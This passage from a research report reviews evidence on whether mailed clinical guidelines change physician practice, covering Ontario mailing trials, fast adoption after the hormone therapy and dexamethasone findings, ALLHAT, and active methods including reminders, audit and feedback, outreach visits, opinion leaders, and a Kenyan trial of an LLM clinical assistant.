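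Presseau, Grimshaw and colleagues (2016), in *A theory-based process evaluation alongside a randomised controlled trial*, found much the same for thiazides. Mean intention was 5.9 out of 7 before the mailing and didn't change significantly after it. They also used the control group to check whether the theory predicted what doctors said they did. With every quantity measured in standard deviations, they estimated

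$$I = 0.28A + 0.28N + 0.40C, \qquad B = 0.63I + 0.04C$$

Here $A$ is attitude, $N$ subjective norm, $C$ perceived control, $I$ intention, and $B$ the number of thiazide prescriptions the doctor reported for their last ten newly diagnosed elderly patients. The first equation accounted for 74% of the variation in intention, and the second for 43% of the variation in reported prescribing.

These estimates suggest that high intentions left a little more room for improvement than the researchers' explanation implies. Doctors who scored one point higher on intention reported prescribing thiazides to about 13 more patients in a hundred. If that relationship is causal, raising every doctor from 5.9 to the maximum of 7 would have increased reported prescribing by about 14 patients in a hundred. But the article raised intention by only an estimated 0.08 points, which would correspond to about one extra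 patient in a hundred, and even that increase could easily be due to chance.

### Can we believe the doctors' answers?

Only 31.3% of the doctors invited to the retinal survey answered both questionnaires, although the researchers paid 20 Canadian dollars for each one. The figure for the thiazide survey was 31.0%. The doctors who answered the thiazide survey were more likely than those who didn't to have a university post (9.2% against 2.1%) and to belong to the national college of family physicians, so they may have been unusually keen on guidelines. The researchers found no such difference in the retinal survey, but the doctors who didn't answer both questionnaires may still have had weaker intentions than those who did.

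The doctors who did answer may have exaggerated. In the thiazide survey, they reported prescribing the drug to an average of 6.6 of their last ten eligible patients, but the trial's records showed a rate of about 28% for all doctors. That 38-point gap is larger than the 27 points Adams and colleagues found in a typical study. Presseau and colleagues doubt that the doctors were trying to give pleasing answers, because they admitted to prescribing thiazides to only two-thirds of these patients. But the true share was probably much lower, so this isn't very reassuring. If doctors overstate what they do, they probably also overstate what they intend to do.

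The scores have two possible explanations. Most doctors may have sincerely intended to follow the advice, but something else got in the way. Or many may have known the approved answer but been less committed than they claimed, in which case there was room to persuade them and the messages didn't. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the surveys. I would put more weight on obstacles for retinal screening, which depends on patients and specialists, than for thiazides, which a doctor can prescribe in a minute. But most doctors in the thiazide survey gave medical reasons for choosing another drug, such as side effects or a second illness, and about one in ten expressed beliefs against thiazides.

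Some doctors may never have read the messages. In a 1997 telephone survey of 500 Ontario physicians, 71% recalled receiving *informed*, and 53% of those, or about 38% of all physicians, read most or every issue. If these readers were the only doctors who noticed the messages about eyes, the upper limit of 1.1 points for the whole group would allow a gain of up to about 3 points among them. The card was on the front page, so it was harder to miss than the article, but Howie and colleagues point out that many doctors may not open their own mail.

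### A bigger mailing with a new guideline

The Canadian Diabetes Association updated its national guidelines in December 2008 and had reason to think a better package might succeed. The full guidelines ran to about 200 pages, so the association condensed the parts on heart disease into a brightly coloured box containing an eight-page summary, a four-page synopsis, a laminated card with a simple flowchart, and a pad of tear-off sheets for patients. *Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care* tested the box. In this trial, which dominated a meta-analysis in the previous section, researchers randomly assigned 4,007 Ontario practices, with 933,789 diabetes patients, to receive the box in June 2009 or May 2010, and compared the two groups during the months between.

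In both groups, 2.5% of patients died or had a non-fatal heart attack. Ten months is too short for better prescribing to prevent many deaths, so this result is weak evidence of whether doctors changed what they did. The researchers also examined the charts of 1,592 high-risk patients from 80 practices. Statin use was 88.1% with the toolkit and 91.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But so many of these patients already took statins that the toolkit could hardly have increased use. The researchers approached 767 practices to recruit the 80, and the doctors who agreed may have been better than average.

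The province's prescription records are more informative. At the start, about 69% of all patients aged 65 and over were taking a statin. That left about 129,000 who were not, so there was plenty of room for improvement on a simple prescribing decision. Over the next ten months, 12.4% of these patients in the toolkit group and 12.5% in the control group started one. The confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about half a percentage point.

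Four secondary outcomes were significantly worse in the toolkit group, and none was significantly better. Fewer patients had electrocardiograms (38.8% against 40.2%) or cardiac stress tests (7.8% against 8.1%), fewer started nitrates, which treat angina, and fewer had their blood pressure under control (52.8% against 63.5%). The researchers suggested that a toolkit from a diabetes charity might have drawn doctors' attention to blood sugar and away from the heart, but warned that the results could be due to chance.

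Chance better explains at least two of them. In the ten months before the toolkit went out, 39.5% of patients in the toolkit group had an electrocardiogram, compared with 40.8% in the control group. That gap is almost the same as the later one, and stress tests show the same pattern. The toolkit can't have caused differences that existed before anyone received it. The blood pressure result is larger, but it comes from only 40 practices in each group. The trial also tested about 30 outcomes, so one or two should look significant even if the toolkit had no effect.

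Parsons, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Practice Doesn't Always Make Perfect*, interviewed 13 other family doctors who had probably received the toolkit. Most didn't remember it. The interviews took place 14 to 31 months after the mailings, so the doctors may have forgotten it, but most also said they didn't open their own mail and threw much of it away after a quick look. When they saw the toolkit, they thought it told them what they already knew. They liked the laminated card, but most called the patient sheets a waste of paper.

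The 80 doctors in the chart study were also confident that they knew the guidelines. When the researchers showed them the results from their own patients' charts, many were surprised at how often they had missed the targets, and some blamed the patients. Parsons and colleagues conclude that the doctors had needs they didn't perceive. The surveys on intention did not account for the possibility that a doctor knows a guideline, intends to follow it and mistakenly believes that they already do. Such a doctor would have no reason to read another summary of it.

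### What these trials can't rule out

All four trials took place in one province with public health insurance, and each tested a single mailing. Repeated mailings might help. *Redesigning printed educational materials for primary care physicians* describes a 2004 trial by Dormuth and colleagues in which doctors in British Columbia received a series of 12 letters about drug treatment. No single letter had a significant effect. When the letters were analyzed together, the probability that a doctor would prescribe the recommended drug instead of another in its class rose by 30% in the three months after a letter. This is a relative increase, equal to 6 percentage points if the starting share were 20%. Combining 12 letters gives the analysis more data, which makes it possible to detect effects too small to see one letter at a time, so the result doesn't show that doctors need to hear from a trusted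 source many times.

A British Columbia effect of that size would still be hard to reconcile with Ontario's results if every mailing worked equally well. *Data feedback and behavioural change intervention to improve primary care prescribing safety*, a trial conducted elsewhere, also found no evidence that emailed educational material reduced high-risk prescribing. This is weaker evidence than the Ontario results because the practices that got only the email were the trial's comparison group, so the researchers had to judge the email's effect from the trend over time.

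A more serious limit is that the control doctors could still read the guidelines, and in the newsletter trials they received the same newsletter issue without the message. As in other mailing trials, the results show only what a mailing adds to publication. If publication had already changed the practice of every doctor who was willing to change, the trials would find no effect from the mailing even though publication had worked.

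This is more likely because the team looked for large gaps between guidelines and practice, and so selected advice that many doctors had access to but hadn't followed. The Canadian guideline on eye screening dated from 1998, and the large trial supporting thiazides from 2002. A message containing new information might have more effect. The toolkit partly tested this idea. It highlighted new recommendations on testing for heart disease, and testing didn't increase, but the control doctors could read the new guideline too.

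### How the null results fit with a positive average

These trials are consistent with Cochrane's average gain of 4 points. That average is a median, so it gives large trials no extra weight, and Ontario's results fall in the quarter of trials that found a gain of 1 point or less. Howie and colleagues note that the retinal and thiazide results influenced the 2020 review.

Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain all four results. If each trial had an independent one-in-four chance of landing in the bottom quarter, all four would land there once in 256 tries. But the three newsletter trials weren't independent of each other, because they used the same format on mostly the same doctors within six months. If those three count as one test and the toolkit trial as another, the chance is one in 16, which is unusual but not extraordinary.

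Two explanations seem plausible, and both may be true. The first is that small trials may exaggerate the usual effect, for the reasons in the previous section. Ontario's doctors hadn't volunteered and didn't know anyone was studying them, so these trials probably better reflect the effect of an ordinary mailing. The second is that mailings may work only when they give doctors information they lack. Grudniewicz and colleagues' idea that only specialists respond would also fit, but the British Columbia letters may be an exception.

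Howie and colleagues suggest that health systems could safely abandon printed materials. That seems right for further reminders about familiar advice, though it also depends on cost. Zwarenstein and colleagues estimated that a 5-point rise in retinal screening would prevent blindness in more than 100 Ontarians a year. The confidence interval extended to a rise of 1.1 points, which would prevent blindness in more than 20 a year for little more than the price of printing a card. But the most likely gain was zero, and each extra card makes a busy doctor slightly less likely to read the next one.

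## When has publication been followed by fast change?

The Ontario mailings repeated advice that most doctors had already heard, and practice didn't change. New findings sometimes change practice quickly. American hormone prescriptions fell by about a third within a year of a trial report in July 2002, and British hospitals sharply increased their use of a cheap steroid for severe COVID-19 within weeks of an announcement in June 2020. These are the best counterexamples to the claim that publication changes little, but in both cases newspapers, patients or government officials were responsible for much of the change. ALLHAT, a large trial of blood pressure drugs reported in December 2002, changed prescribing slowly.

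### Hormone therapy after July 2002

In the 1990s, more and more American women were prescribed hormones after menopause, because most doctors believed the drugs were good for them. *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford, 2004) reports that annual prescriptions rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999, enough for about 15 million women, then stayed level until June 2002. In July, the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large US research program, reported that estrogen combined with progestin raised the risk of heart disease, stroke, blood clots and breast cancer. In the first half of 2003, prescriptions for Prempro, the leading combined pill, were 66% lower than a year earlier. According to figures from its manufacturer, Wyeth, the number of women taking Prempro fell from 3.4 million to 700,000 (American Medical News, 2004).

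The change lasted. Yang and Toriola (2024) estimate in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* that 26.9% of American women past menopause used hormone therapy in 1999 and 4.7% in 2020.

The change also went further than the evidence did, so its speed isn't necessarily a sign of good adherence. Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains only estrogen, fell by 33%, although the WHI's separate trial of estrogen alone didn't report until 2004. *Changes in U.S. prescribing patterns of menopausal hormone therapy, 2001-2003* found no significant difference between the declines for the two types of therapy after adjusting for patients' characteristics. Many women and doctors seem to have reacted to a general alarm about hormones. This may have been a sensible precaution, but *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* notes that the women in the trial were 63 on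 average, and most were more than a decade past their last period. Yang and Toriola found the greatest declines among women aged 52 to 64, many of whom were younger than the trial's average.

Newspapers carried the news to patients as well as doctors. *Changes in newspaper coverage about hormone therapy* (2006) examined 663 articles in 26 American newspapers and found at least eight times as many in the month of the WHI report as in any earlier period. The study compared this with the coverage of HERS, a 1998 trial that had also challenged hormone use but was followed by little change. In Marin County, California, use of combined therapy fell by 14% between the two trials and by 57% in the years after the WHI report, according to *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates*. Publicity is one explanation for the difference. Another is that HERS studied women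 who already had heart disease, so doctors could reasonably have thought its results didn't apply to most of their patients.

Companies also cut their spending on promoting hormone therapy by 37% and stopped advertising it to consumers, while prescriptions fell by 32%, according to *Promotion and prescribing of hormone therapy after report of harm* (2004). HealthDay's *HRT promotions plummet after negative study* (2004) reports that the researchers thought the cutback may have contributed to the fall in prescriptions. Falling demand could also have caused the cutback, since a company has little reason to advertise a drug that patients are abandoning.

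### Dexamethasone after June 2020

RECOVERY, a trial of COVID-19 treatments, enrolled patients at more than 175 British hospitals. On 16 June 2020, its leaders announced that dexamethasone, a steroid in use since the 1960s, saved lives. The University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) reports that the drug cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among others on oxygen. Treating about 8 ventilated patients, or about 25 of the others on oxygen, would prevent one death. Patients who needed no help breathing didn't benefit. Their death rate was 1.22 times as high with the drug, though the confidence interval (0.86 to 1.75) is consistent with no effect.

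*Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19* (Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues, 2022) tracked steroid use in 237 British hospitals. In the week before the announcement, 27.5% of patients on oxygen received a steroid. An interrupted time series analysis estimated an immediate jump of 20 percentage points, from 29% to 49%, five times the average gain from mailing a guideline. Use kept rising until October and stood at 75–80% in January 2021. Even so, in an interim report in autumn 2020, the same research group estimated that 55% of patients on oxygen had received a steroid and called the adoption "delayed".

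Steroid use didn't change after the announcement in patients who weren't on oxygen. If better record-keeping or general enthusiasm for steroids had caused the jump, use should have risen in this group too. But the trial also gave doctors a reason to avoid steroids in these patients, and 15.3% still received one. Some probably needed it for another illness, such as asthma. Still, the announcement led doctors to start giving steroids to patients on oxygen within weeks, and it had no visible effect on steroid use in the others.

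Uptake was also lower where the advice was more complicated. Among women aged 18 to 55 with moderate or severe COVID-19, 54.2% of the 155 who were pregnant received a steroid, compared with 87.8% of those who weren't pregnant. The official advice on pregnancy involved a different steroid, prednisolone, and doctors may also have feared harming the baby. In addition, the June guidelines covered everyone on oxygen, but the September versions covered only severe or critical cases, so some doctors who withheld steroids from milder cases were following the newer advice.

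On the day the trial result was announced, the British government also acted to get dexamethasone into use. The Chief Medical Officer sent hospitals an alert. MHRA's *CMO Messaging*, the medicines regulator's bulletin about the alert, told clinicians to consider the drug for patients on oxygen and said supplies were adequate. According to HuffPost UK's *Lifesaving Coronavirus Drug Approved For Immediate Use By NHS* (2020), the health secretary authorised its use that day, the country had 200,000 courses in stock, and a course cost £5. SPS's *Dexamethasone in the treatment of COVID-19*, a commentary from a pharmacy service, notes that the alert also recommended setting local policies. NHS England's *COVID treatment developed in the NHS saves a million lives* (2021) reports that patients could get the drug on hospital wards within hours. Many hospitals also had staff who already knew the trial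 because they had taken part in it.

American hospitals moved quickly without the British alert. *A learning health system approach to the COVID‐19 pandemic* found that dexamethasone use rose rapidly in 22 hospitals of one health system around the time the preliminary results came out. The later journal article didn't increase use further. But these hospitals had a committee that issued 45 versions of its own COVID-19 guideline in a little over 14 months, so their doctors weren't relying on a press release either. In Singapore, local experts had warned against widespread use until a peer-reviewed journal published the details, according to the Ministry of Health's *Should dexamethasone be used for COVID-19?* (2020).

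### ALLHAT and the slow return of thiazides

ALLHAT compared a thiazide, one of the cheap diuretics in the Ontario trials, with two newer types of blood pressure drug. Patients had similar rates of coronary heart disease on all three, but those on the thiazide had lower rates of heart failure, a secondary outcome. The next American guideline on blood pressure, JNC 7, recommended thiazides as the first choice for patients with no particular reason to take something else.

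*Antihypertensive Medication Classes Used among Medicare Beneficiaries Initiating Treatment in 2007–2010* cites several studies that found a 5–10% increase in patients starting on thiazides after the ALLHAT trial and the guideline. If these are percentage points, ALLHAT changed prescribing more than an average mailing does, and the change seems slow only when compared with the uptake of dexamethasone. But thiazide use could have risen much further, since about three years after ALLHAT, fewer than three in ten newly treated patients in the Ontario thiazide trial started on a thiazide alone.

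*A quasi-experimental test of an intervention* followed two groups of doctors in the US health system for military veterans. Thiazide use was already rising in one group before the ALLHAT results came out, and it began to rise in the other when they did. Neither rise stood out clearly from month-to-month variation. The first statistically significant shift came in August 2003, in one group only. That month, its doctors heard at a meeting that a senior official intended to return any savings from thiazides to the medical centers that achieved them, and they discussed using the money to hire another clinician. The timing may be a coincidence, but the doctors had already known about the trial for eight months.

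In an earlier Canadian case, however, prescribing changed more around the time of a mailing than it did as trial evidence accumulated. *First-Line First?* found that first-line thiazide use in British Columbia rose in late 1995 and 1996, after a university group mailed every prescribing doctor two letters on the subject. Use then stayed near 30% for years while the evidence for thiazides grew.

### Was any of this passive dissemination?

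| | Hormone therapy | Dexamethasone | ALLHAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What doctors had to do | Stop a drug, or not start it | Start a drug | Choose an older drug first |
| Press coverage | At least eight times the earlier level | Very heavy, including a prime minister's press conference | Unclear |
| Patients | Many women stopped | Publicity may have made them more willing | Little reason to ask for a change |
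| Official action | Label changes, some still under discussion in 2004 | Alert and authorisation on the same day | National guideline soon afterwards |
| Marketing | Makers cut promotion | No campaign needed | Rival drugs had companies behind them |
| Cost and supply | Nothing to buy | £5 a course, with a national stockpile | Cheap and widely available |

ALLHAT comes closest to passive dissemination, at least until someone offered to return the savings. The hormone results are a mixed case, because nobody ran a program to make doctors stop prescribing, but newspaper coverage had much the same effect as a campaign aimed at patients. The dexamethasone alert would count as passive by itself, but combined with a stockpile, local policies and a minister's authorisation, it was part of an active implementation effort organized in a day.

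### What before-and-after figures can show

None of these episodes had a randomized control group, so all the evidence comes from comparing use before and after a date. For hormones, this evidence is fairly strong. Prescriptions had been level for about three years, so an existing trend can't explain the fall, and it's hard to think of another event in July 2002 that would have led millions of women to stop taking hormones.

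Such figures can't show which part of the event mattered, because the dexamethasone announcement, the alert and the minister's authorisation all came on the same day.

Comparing only two points in time is even riskier. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) describes American hospitals' use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors hoped would treat COVID-19. Almost 50% of patients received it in March 2020, and 3–4% did after the RECOVERY trial's results, published in December, showed that it didn't work. But use had already dropped to about 7% by May, so the publication can explain at most a few percentage points of the fall.

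The method also favours dramatic cases, because a gain of 4 points spread over two years is harder to distinguish from the existing trend than a jump of 20 points in a week. And people remember the WHI and RECOVERY partly because practice changed so fast. The two cases show that publication can coincide with rapid change, but to learn how often it does, we would need a list of all important trials, chosen without knowing what happened next.

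### Do the usual explanations fit?

Dexamethasone had a large benefit, and ALLHAT found no difference on its main outcome, so the size of the effect could explain why dexamethasone spread faster. It explains the hormone case less well. Doctors had prescribed hormones for decades without noticing the harm, which suggests it was too small or too slow to see in an ordinary practice. The women who stopped were responding to a report of a danger they couldn't observe.

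Prescribing a thiazide is as easy as prescribing dexamethasone, so simplicity doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. Doctors were also able to change their habits with blood pressure drugs. *The Effects of Mandatory Prescribing of Thiazides for Newly Treated, Uncomplicated Hypertension* studied 61 Norwegian practices when a new rule required doctors to try thiazides first. Thiazides' share of prescriptions rose from about 10% to 25%, and much of the increase came in the three months before the rule took effect.

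Stopping a drug may be easier than starting one if patients hear the news, because either the doctor or the patient can end a treatment, but both usually have to agree to begin it. If the news persuades a share $d$ of doctors and, independently, a share $w$ of patients, then

$$P(\text{stop}) = 1 - (1-d)(1-w), \qquad P(\text{start}) = d \times w$$

Suppose either the doctor or the patient can stop a drug, but both must agree to start one. If a publication persuades 40% of doctors and 40% of patients, 64% of patients stop a harmful drug, but only 16% start a useful one. If patients never hear about the publication, 40% stop the harmful drug. These figures assume that doctors and patients are persuaded independently, which is unrealistic because they talk to each other, but they show how much publicity could add to a warning.

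Fear of harm doesn't reliably change practice without that publicity. The ALLHAT researchers stopped testing a fourth drug, doxazosin, in 2000 because it was riskier than the diuretic and no more effective. According to the health website EmpowHER, which is a weak source, doxazosin use declined only modestly. A finding of no benefit can have even less effect. Glasziou and colleagues report that about 35% of American hospital patients with COVID-19 were receiving the antiviral remdesivir in October 2020, when a large World Health Organization trial found that it didn't reduce deaths, ventilation or time in hospital. By December, about 45% were. American hospitals had taken up dexamethasone within weeks during the same pandemic. But regulators had authorised remdesivir, and the new trial gave doctors no reason to think it was dangerous.

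Money isn't decisive either, since Wyeth couldn't prevent the change even though it lost most of its Prempro users. But doctors didn't earn their living from Prempro, and they might be more resistant to a recommendation that cut their own income. Evidence from the veterans' clinics suggests that a financial reward can help even when clinicians already know the advice.

Dexamethasone was probably adopted faster because few people had to make the decision, as a hospital can write one policy for all its doctors. (Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, too.) But fast change doesn't require few decision-makers, because hormone use also changed quickly even though millions of women and their doctors decided separately.

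The best-known list of such features comes from Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas spread. *Evaluation of a tailored, multi-component intervention* summarizes his five attributes: relative advantage (how much better the new practice is than the old one), compatibility with existing values and habits, complexity, trialability (whether people can try it on a small scale first) and observability (whether they can see the results). It cites a review by Grilli and Lomas, which found that trialability was the most important of the five for guidelines and that complexity was linked to low adherence.

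Dexamethasone does well on nearly all five attributes. Thiazides do well on compatibility, complexity and trialability, but still spread slowly. Dropping hormones was simple, but it went against what most doctors believed, and the women who did it couldn't see its benefits. Relative advantage fits the three cases best, but people judged that advantage partly from the newspapers. *A study of guidelines for respiratory tract infections* takes another list of attributes from work by Grol and colleagues. It includes whether a recommendation is concrete and whether it requires new skills, extra resources or a change of routine. None of the three messages needed new skills or much money, so most of that list doesn't distinguish between them either.

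Compatibility with existing practice can even reduce a guideline's use. In *Evaluation of a tailored, multi-component intervention*, physical therapists received guidelines that were easy to try and close to their usual practice. The effect on guideline use was modest, possibly because the therapists saw little need to consult a document that confirmed what they were already doing.

Reviews of many guidelines offer some support for these lists, but little precision. *Factors influencing the implementation of clinical guidelines for health care professionals* found that earlier reviews mentioned complexity more often than any other guideline characteristic, though all of those reviews scored poorly for quality. Their findings also conflicted on whether guidelines do better when their users help to write them. *Implementation of healthcare guidelines in public health*, a recent review of reviews,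 again names complexity, compatibility and observability. Simple advice therefore probably has an advantage over complicated advice, but these attributes can't predict whether a particular guideline will raise adherence by 2 points or by 20. Three famous cases are too few to make such predictions possible, because six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations, and many explanations will fit three of them.

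### When information alone might be enough

These cases suggest that information alone may change practice quickly when it is new to its recipients, reports a large benefit or a frightening harm, and can be acted on immediately with what they already have. It should work even better if it also reaches someone who can press for the change, as it did with hormones. This hypothesis rests on a few case studies, and neither of the two cases of fast change tests it cleanly, because neither involved information alone.

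ALLHAT fits the hypothesis because its message was easy to act on but offered most patients only a modest advantage. The 1998 hormone trial fits less well, because use hardly changed even though the results were new and stopping was easy. Publicity may therefore be necessary, not just helpful. Most guideline recommendations are much further from meeting these conditions. The advice to check the feet of people with diabetes, for example, has been familiar to doctors for years, its benefit is slow to appear, and someone has to arrange the check every year.

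## What works better than sending out a guideline, and at what cost?

A health service that wants more annual diabetic foot checks has to do more than publish a guideline. It can remind doctors during the visit, show them how many checks they missed (audit and feedback), send someone to talk to them, or pay them. In typical trials, these methods raise adherence by about 3 to 11 percentage points. That isn't clearly better than the 4 points for a mailed guideline, and it usually costs far more. But when reviewers give large trials more weight, the estimate for audit and feedback rises and the estimate for mailings falls close to zero.

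### Reminders and default orders

A reminder reaches the doctor at the moment of decision, for example as a note in the patient's record that a foot check is overdue. It helps doctors who might forget and saves them time looking things up, so it should help most when they already agree with the advice. Reminders had the largest median gain in the 2004 review by Grimshaw's team, at 14.1 points. In a more elaborate version, called decision support, software compares the patient's details with the guideline's rules and suggests what to do.

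Computer alerts can work without any teaching. Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, describe a trial in 14 American practices to reduce the use of heavily marketed sleeping pills. Doctors who got alerts and a group teaching session prescribed these pills 0.74 times as often as doctors who got neither, and alerts alone did about as well. *The use of external change agents to promote quality improvement* describes a similar trial in 15 clinics, which compared alerts about drug interactions with the same alerts plus group teaching. The teaching added nothing. Prescriptions of interacting drugs fell by 14.9% in relative terms, but every clinic got the alerts, so there was no control group for this figure.

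A default order is harder to ignore than an alert, because the software has already selected the recommended option and the doctor has to act to depart from it. Inertia, one of Cabana's seven barriers, then makes doctors more likely to follow the guideline. A hospital can also make the discouraged option more work. In a study that Rome's team included, a veterans' health system in Pennsylvania made clinicians document why they were starting a fluoroquinolone, a type of broad-spectrum antibiotic. The prescription rate dropped at once by 2.0 per 1,000 and then declined slowly. But the system also sent educators to prescribers and gave them feedback, and the study had no control group, so the documentation requirement may have caused only part of the drop. The Norwegian rule on thiazides suggests that a requirement can have a much larger effect than a typical reminder.

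Defaults suit recommendations that apply to nearly every patient. If a third of patients need a different treatment, a preselected order could give many of them the wrong one.

### Language-model assistants

Older decision support depends on clinicians entering data in fixed fields, but a language model can read ordinary notes and comment on them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested such an assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without it. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to follow Kenya's treatment guidelines. It checked notes as officers entered them and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Officers received the advice without asking for it and could disregard it.

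The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in about three months of 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the assistant, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with the assistant while the adjusted odds were lower, and neither result shows a clear effect. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

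The records improved more clearly. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they found an appropriate treatment plan in the notes were 1.71 times as high with the assistant. But the trial found no clear difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly or in how they managed high blood pressure. Officers could copy the assistant's text into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes alone.

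Even when good advice came at the right moment, officers often didn't fully follow it. The experts examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant had shown a red signal, and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4%.

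Clinicians also did not reliably filter out bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 2024, an earlier period of the Kenyan program. The assistant's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the records, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The assistant gave harmful advice in 115 cases, and that advice ended up in the final record in 67 of them.

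These results describe a 2025 assistant in one private network that already ran regular audits, and newer models are much more capable. Evidence is growing more slowly than use. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites a survey of 4,609 papers on clinical language models, of which 19 were prospective randomized trials. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a randomized trial of an experimental assistant for patients with complex heart disease, who often have no specialist nearby. *Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* cites a survey in which 66% of American physicians said they already use AI tools regularly.

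### Audit and feedback

In audit and feedback, someone measures a clinician's practice over a period and then shows them the result. It is the natural remedy when doctors wrongly believe they already follow the guideline, like those in the Ontario toolkit trial who were surprised by their own patients' charts.

Audit and feedback is also the most heavily tested active method. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, led by Noah Ivers, covers 292 randomized trials found in searches up to June 2020. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of them, and prescribing was the most common target. The reviewers estimated the effect from 177 trials that compared audit and feedback with a control group and reported adherence to 558 recommended practices. The median gain was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.0 to 8.6. The mean gain was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval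 4.1 to 8.2) in a meta-analysis of the same trials that gave more weight to larger ones. The reviewers had moderate certainty in that estimate.

The mean is more than twice the median partly because a quarter of the results were gains of more than 8.6 points, and large gains raise a mean much more than a median. The median also seems to count every practice measured, so a trial that measured ten practices has ten times the influence of a trial that measured one. The meta-analysis corrected for this. The median is more useful to someone planning a single program, because a typical result is small. The mean is a better guide to the total gain from many programs.

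Gains were larger where adherence started lower. The overall odds ratio was 1.47, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 59.5%.

The design of the feedback seems to matter too. Gains were larger when the feedback

- covered the individual clinician's own practice instead of a team's;
- compared the clinician with top performers or a benchmark;
- came with the involvement of a local champion whom the clinician already knew;
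- used interactive formats, not just a lecture or a written report;
- included help with using the results and a specific plan for improvement.

Comparing clinicians with the average of their peers made no significant difference, perhaps because it reassures everyone above the average. Repeated feedback did worse than feedback given once, which surprised the reviewers. Most of these findings come from comparing trials that had a feature with trials that didn't, and the trials also differed in other ways. For example, researchers might repeat feedback mainly when a habit is stubborn. The evidence is better for comparing clinicians with their peers in some way, and for making the most important problems easy to identify and act on, because some trials randomly assigned clinicians to feedback with or without these features.

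Feedback can also reduce care that patients don't need. *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* combined 16 trials that measured unnecessary antibiotic treatment and found a relative reduction of 23%. If doctors had been starting unnecessary antibiotics in 20% of cases, that would lower the rate to 15.4%. For low-value care in general, *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* found an odds ratio of 0.82 across six trials. It also estimated that the odds ratio in a new trial would probably fall between 0.48 and 1.40, so the next program could plausibly do a lot of good or some harm.

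### Visits and meetings

In educational outreach, a trained visitor, often a pharmacist, talks to doctors one at a time, as drug company representatives have long done, but without selling anything. The visitor asks what the doctor thinks and does, then responds to that doctor's doubts. Outreach therefore suits doctors who disagree with a recommendation or doubt that they can carry it out, problems that an alert can't fix.

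Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* reviewed 69 trials in 2007 and found a median gain of 5.6 points. For prescribing, the median was 4.8 points and the results were fairly consistent. Rome's team later reviewed prescribing studies published between 2007 and 2022. They judged only 36 of the 118 they found reliable enough to summarize, and the median gain in those 36 was 4.0 points.

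Results vary widely around that median. In Nepal, four short visits raised adherence to guidelines on childhood diarrhoea by 48.5 points. In a British trial of 72 practices, Eccles and colleagues sent pharmacists to some practices to discuss antidepressants and mailed the guideline to the rest. Prescribing didn't differ between the groups. This is one of the few trials to compare an active method directly with passive dissemination, though it tested only one topic and one or two visits.

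Educational meetings are cheaper, because one teacher can reach many doctors, but they leave less time for each doctor's doubts. Several reviewers distinguish interactive meetings from lectures. NCETA, an Australian centre for training on addiction, lists interactive meetings among the four methods, out of 16 examined, that were consistently effective. A German trial in Rome's review supports the distinction only in part. All 37 doctors attended a lecture on heart failure, and some also attended four interactive sessions and received individual feedback. Doctors who got the extra training had 3.5 times the odds of prescribing one recommended type of drug. Use of the other recommended drugs didn't differ between the groups, although more of the extra-training group's patients were on the right dose.

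Visits to individual doctors may also work better than group sessions. In the studies that Rome's team summarized, 69% of outcomes improved significantly after individual visits, compared with 42% after other formats. The median gain was 6.8 points for individual visits and 3.0 points for other formats, but that difference could be due to chance.

### A second attempt at the cesarean advice

Doctors in the practices that Gabbay and le May observed changed their habits mainly by talking to colleagues they trusted. The opinion-leader method tries to use that trust. Researchers usually ask clinicians who they go to for advice, then recruit the people named most often to promote the guideline.

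Lomas and his colleagues tested the method on the advice that had failed in Ontario, which was to offer more women with a previous cesarean a trial of labour. According to *Clinician-centred interventions to increase vaginal birth after caesarean section (VBAC)* (Lundgren, Smith and colleagues, 2015), the trial randomly selected 16 community hospitals from 51 that were eligible. Doctors in eight of them got the guideline with a letter asking them to follow it and stressing that the national specialty society had endorsed it. The other eight hospitals tried either audit and feedback or an opinion leader, so the trial compared both methods with just sending out the guideline.

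In the audit hospitals, each obstetrics department agreed on its own criteria for cesareans based on the guideline, audited the charts of every woman with a previous cesarean, and met every three months to discuss the results. In the opinion-leader hospitals, a respected local doctor sent colleagues a binder containing the guideline, followed by sheets on points that worried them. The doctor also hosted a meeting with an outside expert and spent a year discussing the subject with colleagues, formally and informally. *Adjunct clinical interventions that influence vaginal birth after cesarean rates* gives the results after two years.

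| | Mailed guideline | Audit and feedback | Opinion leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a previous cesarean | 1,233 | 524 | 739 |
| Had a trial of labour | 28.3% | 21.4% | 38.2% |
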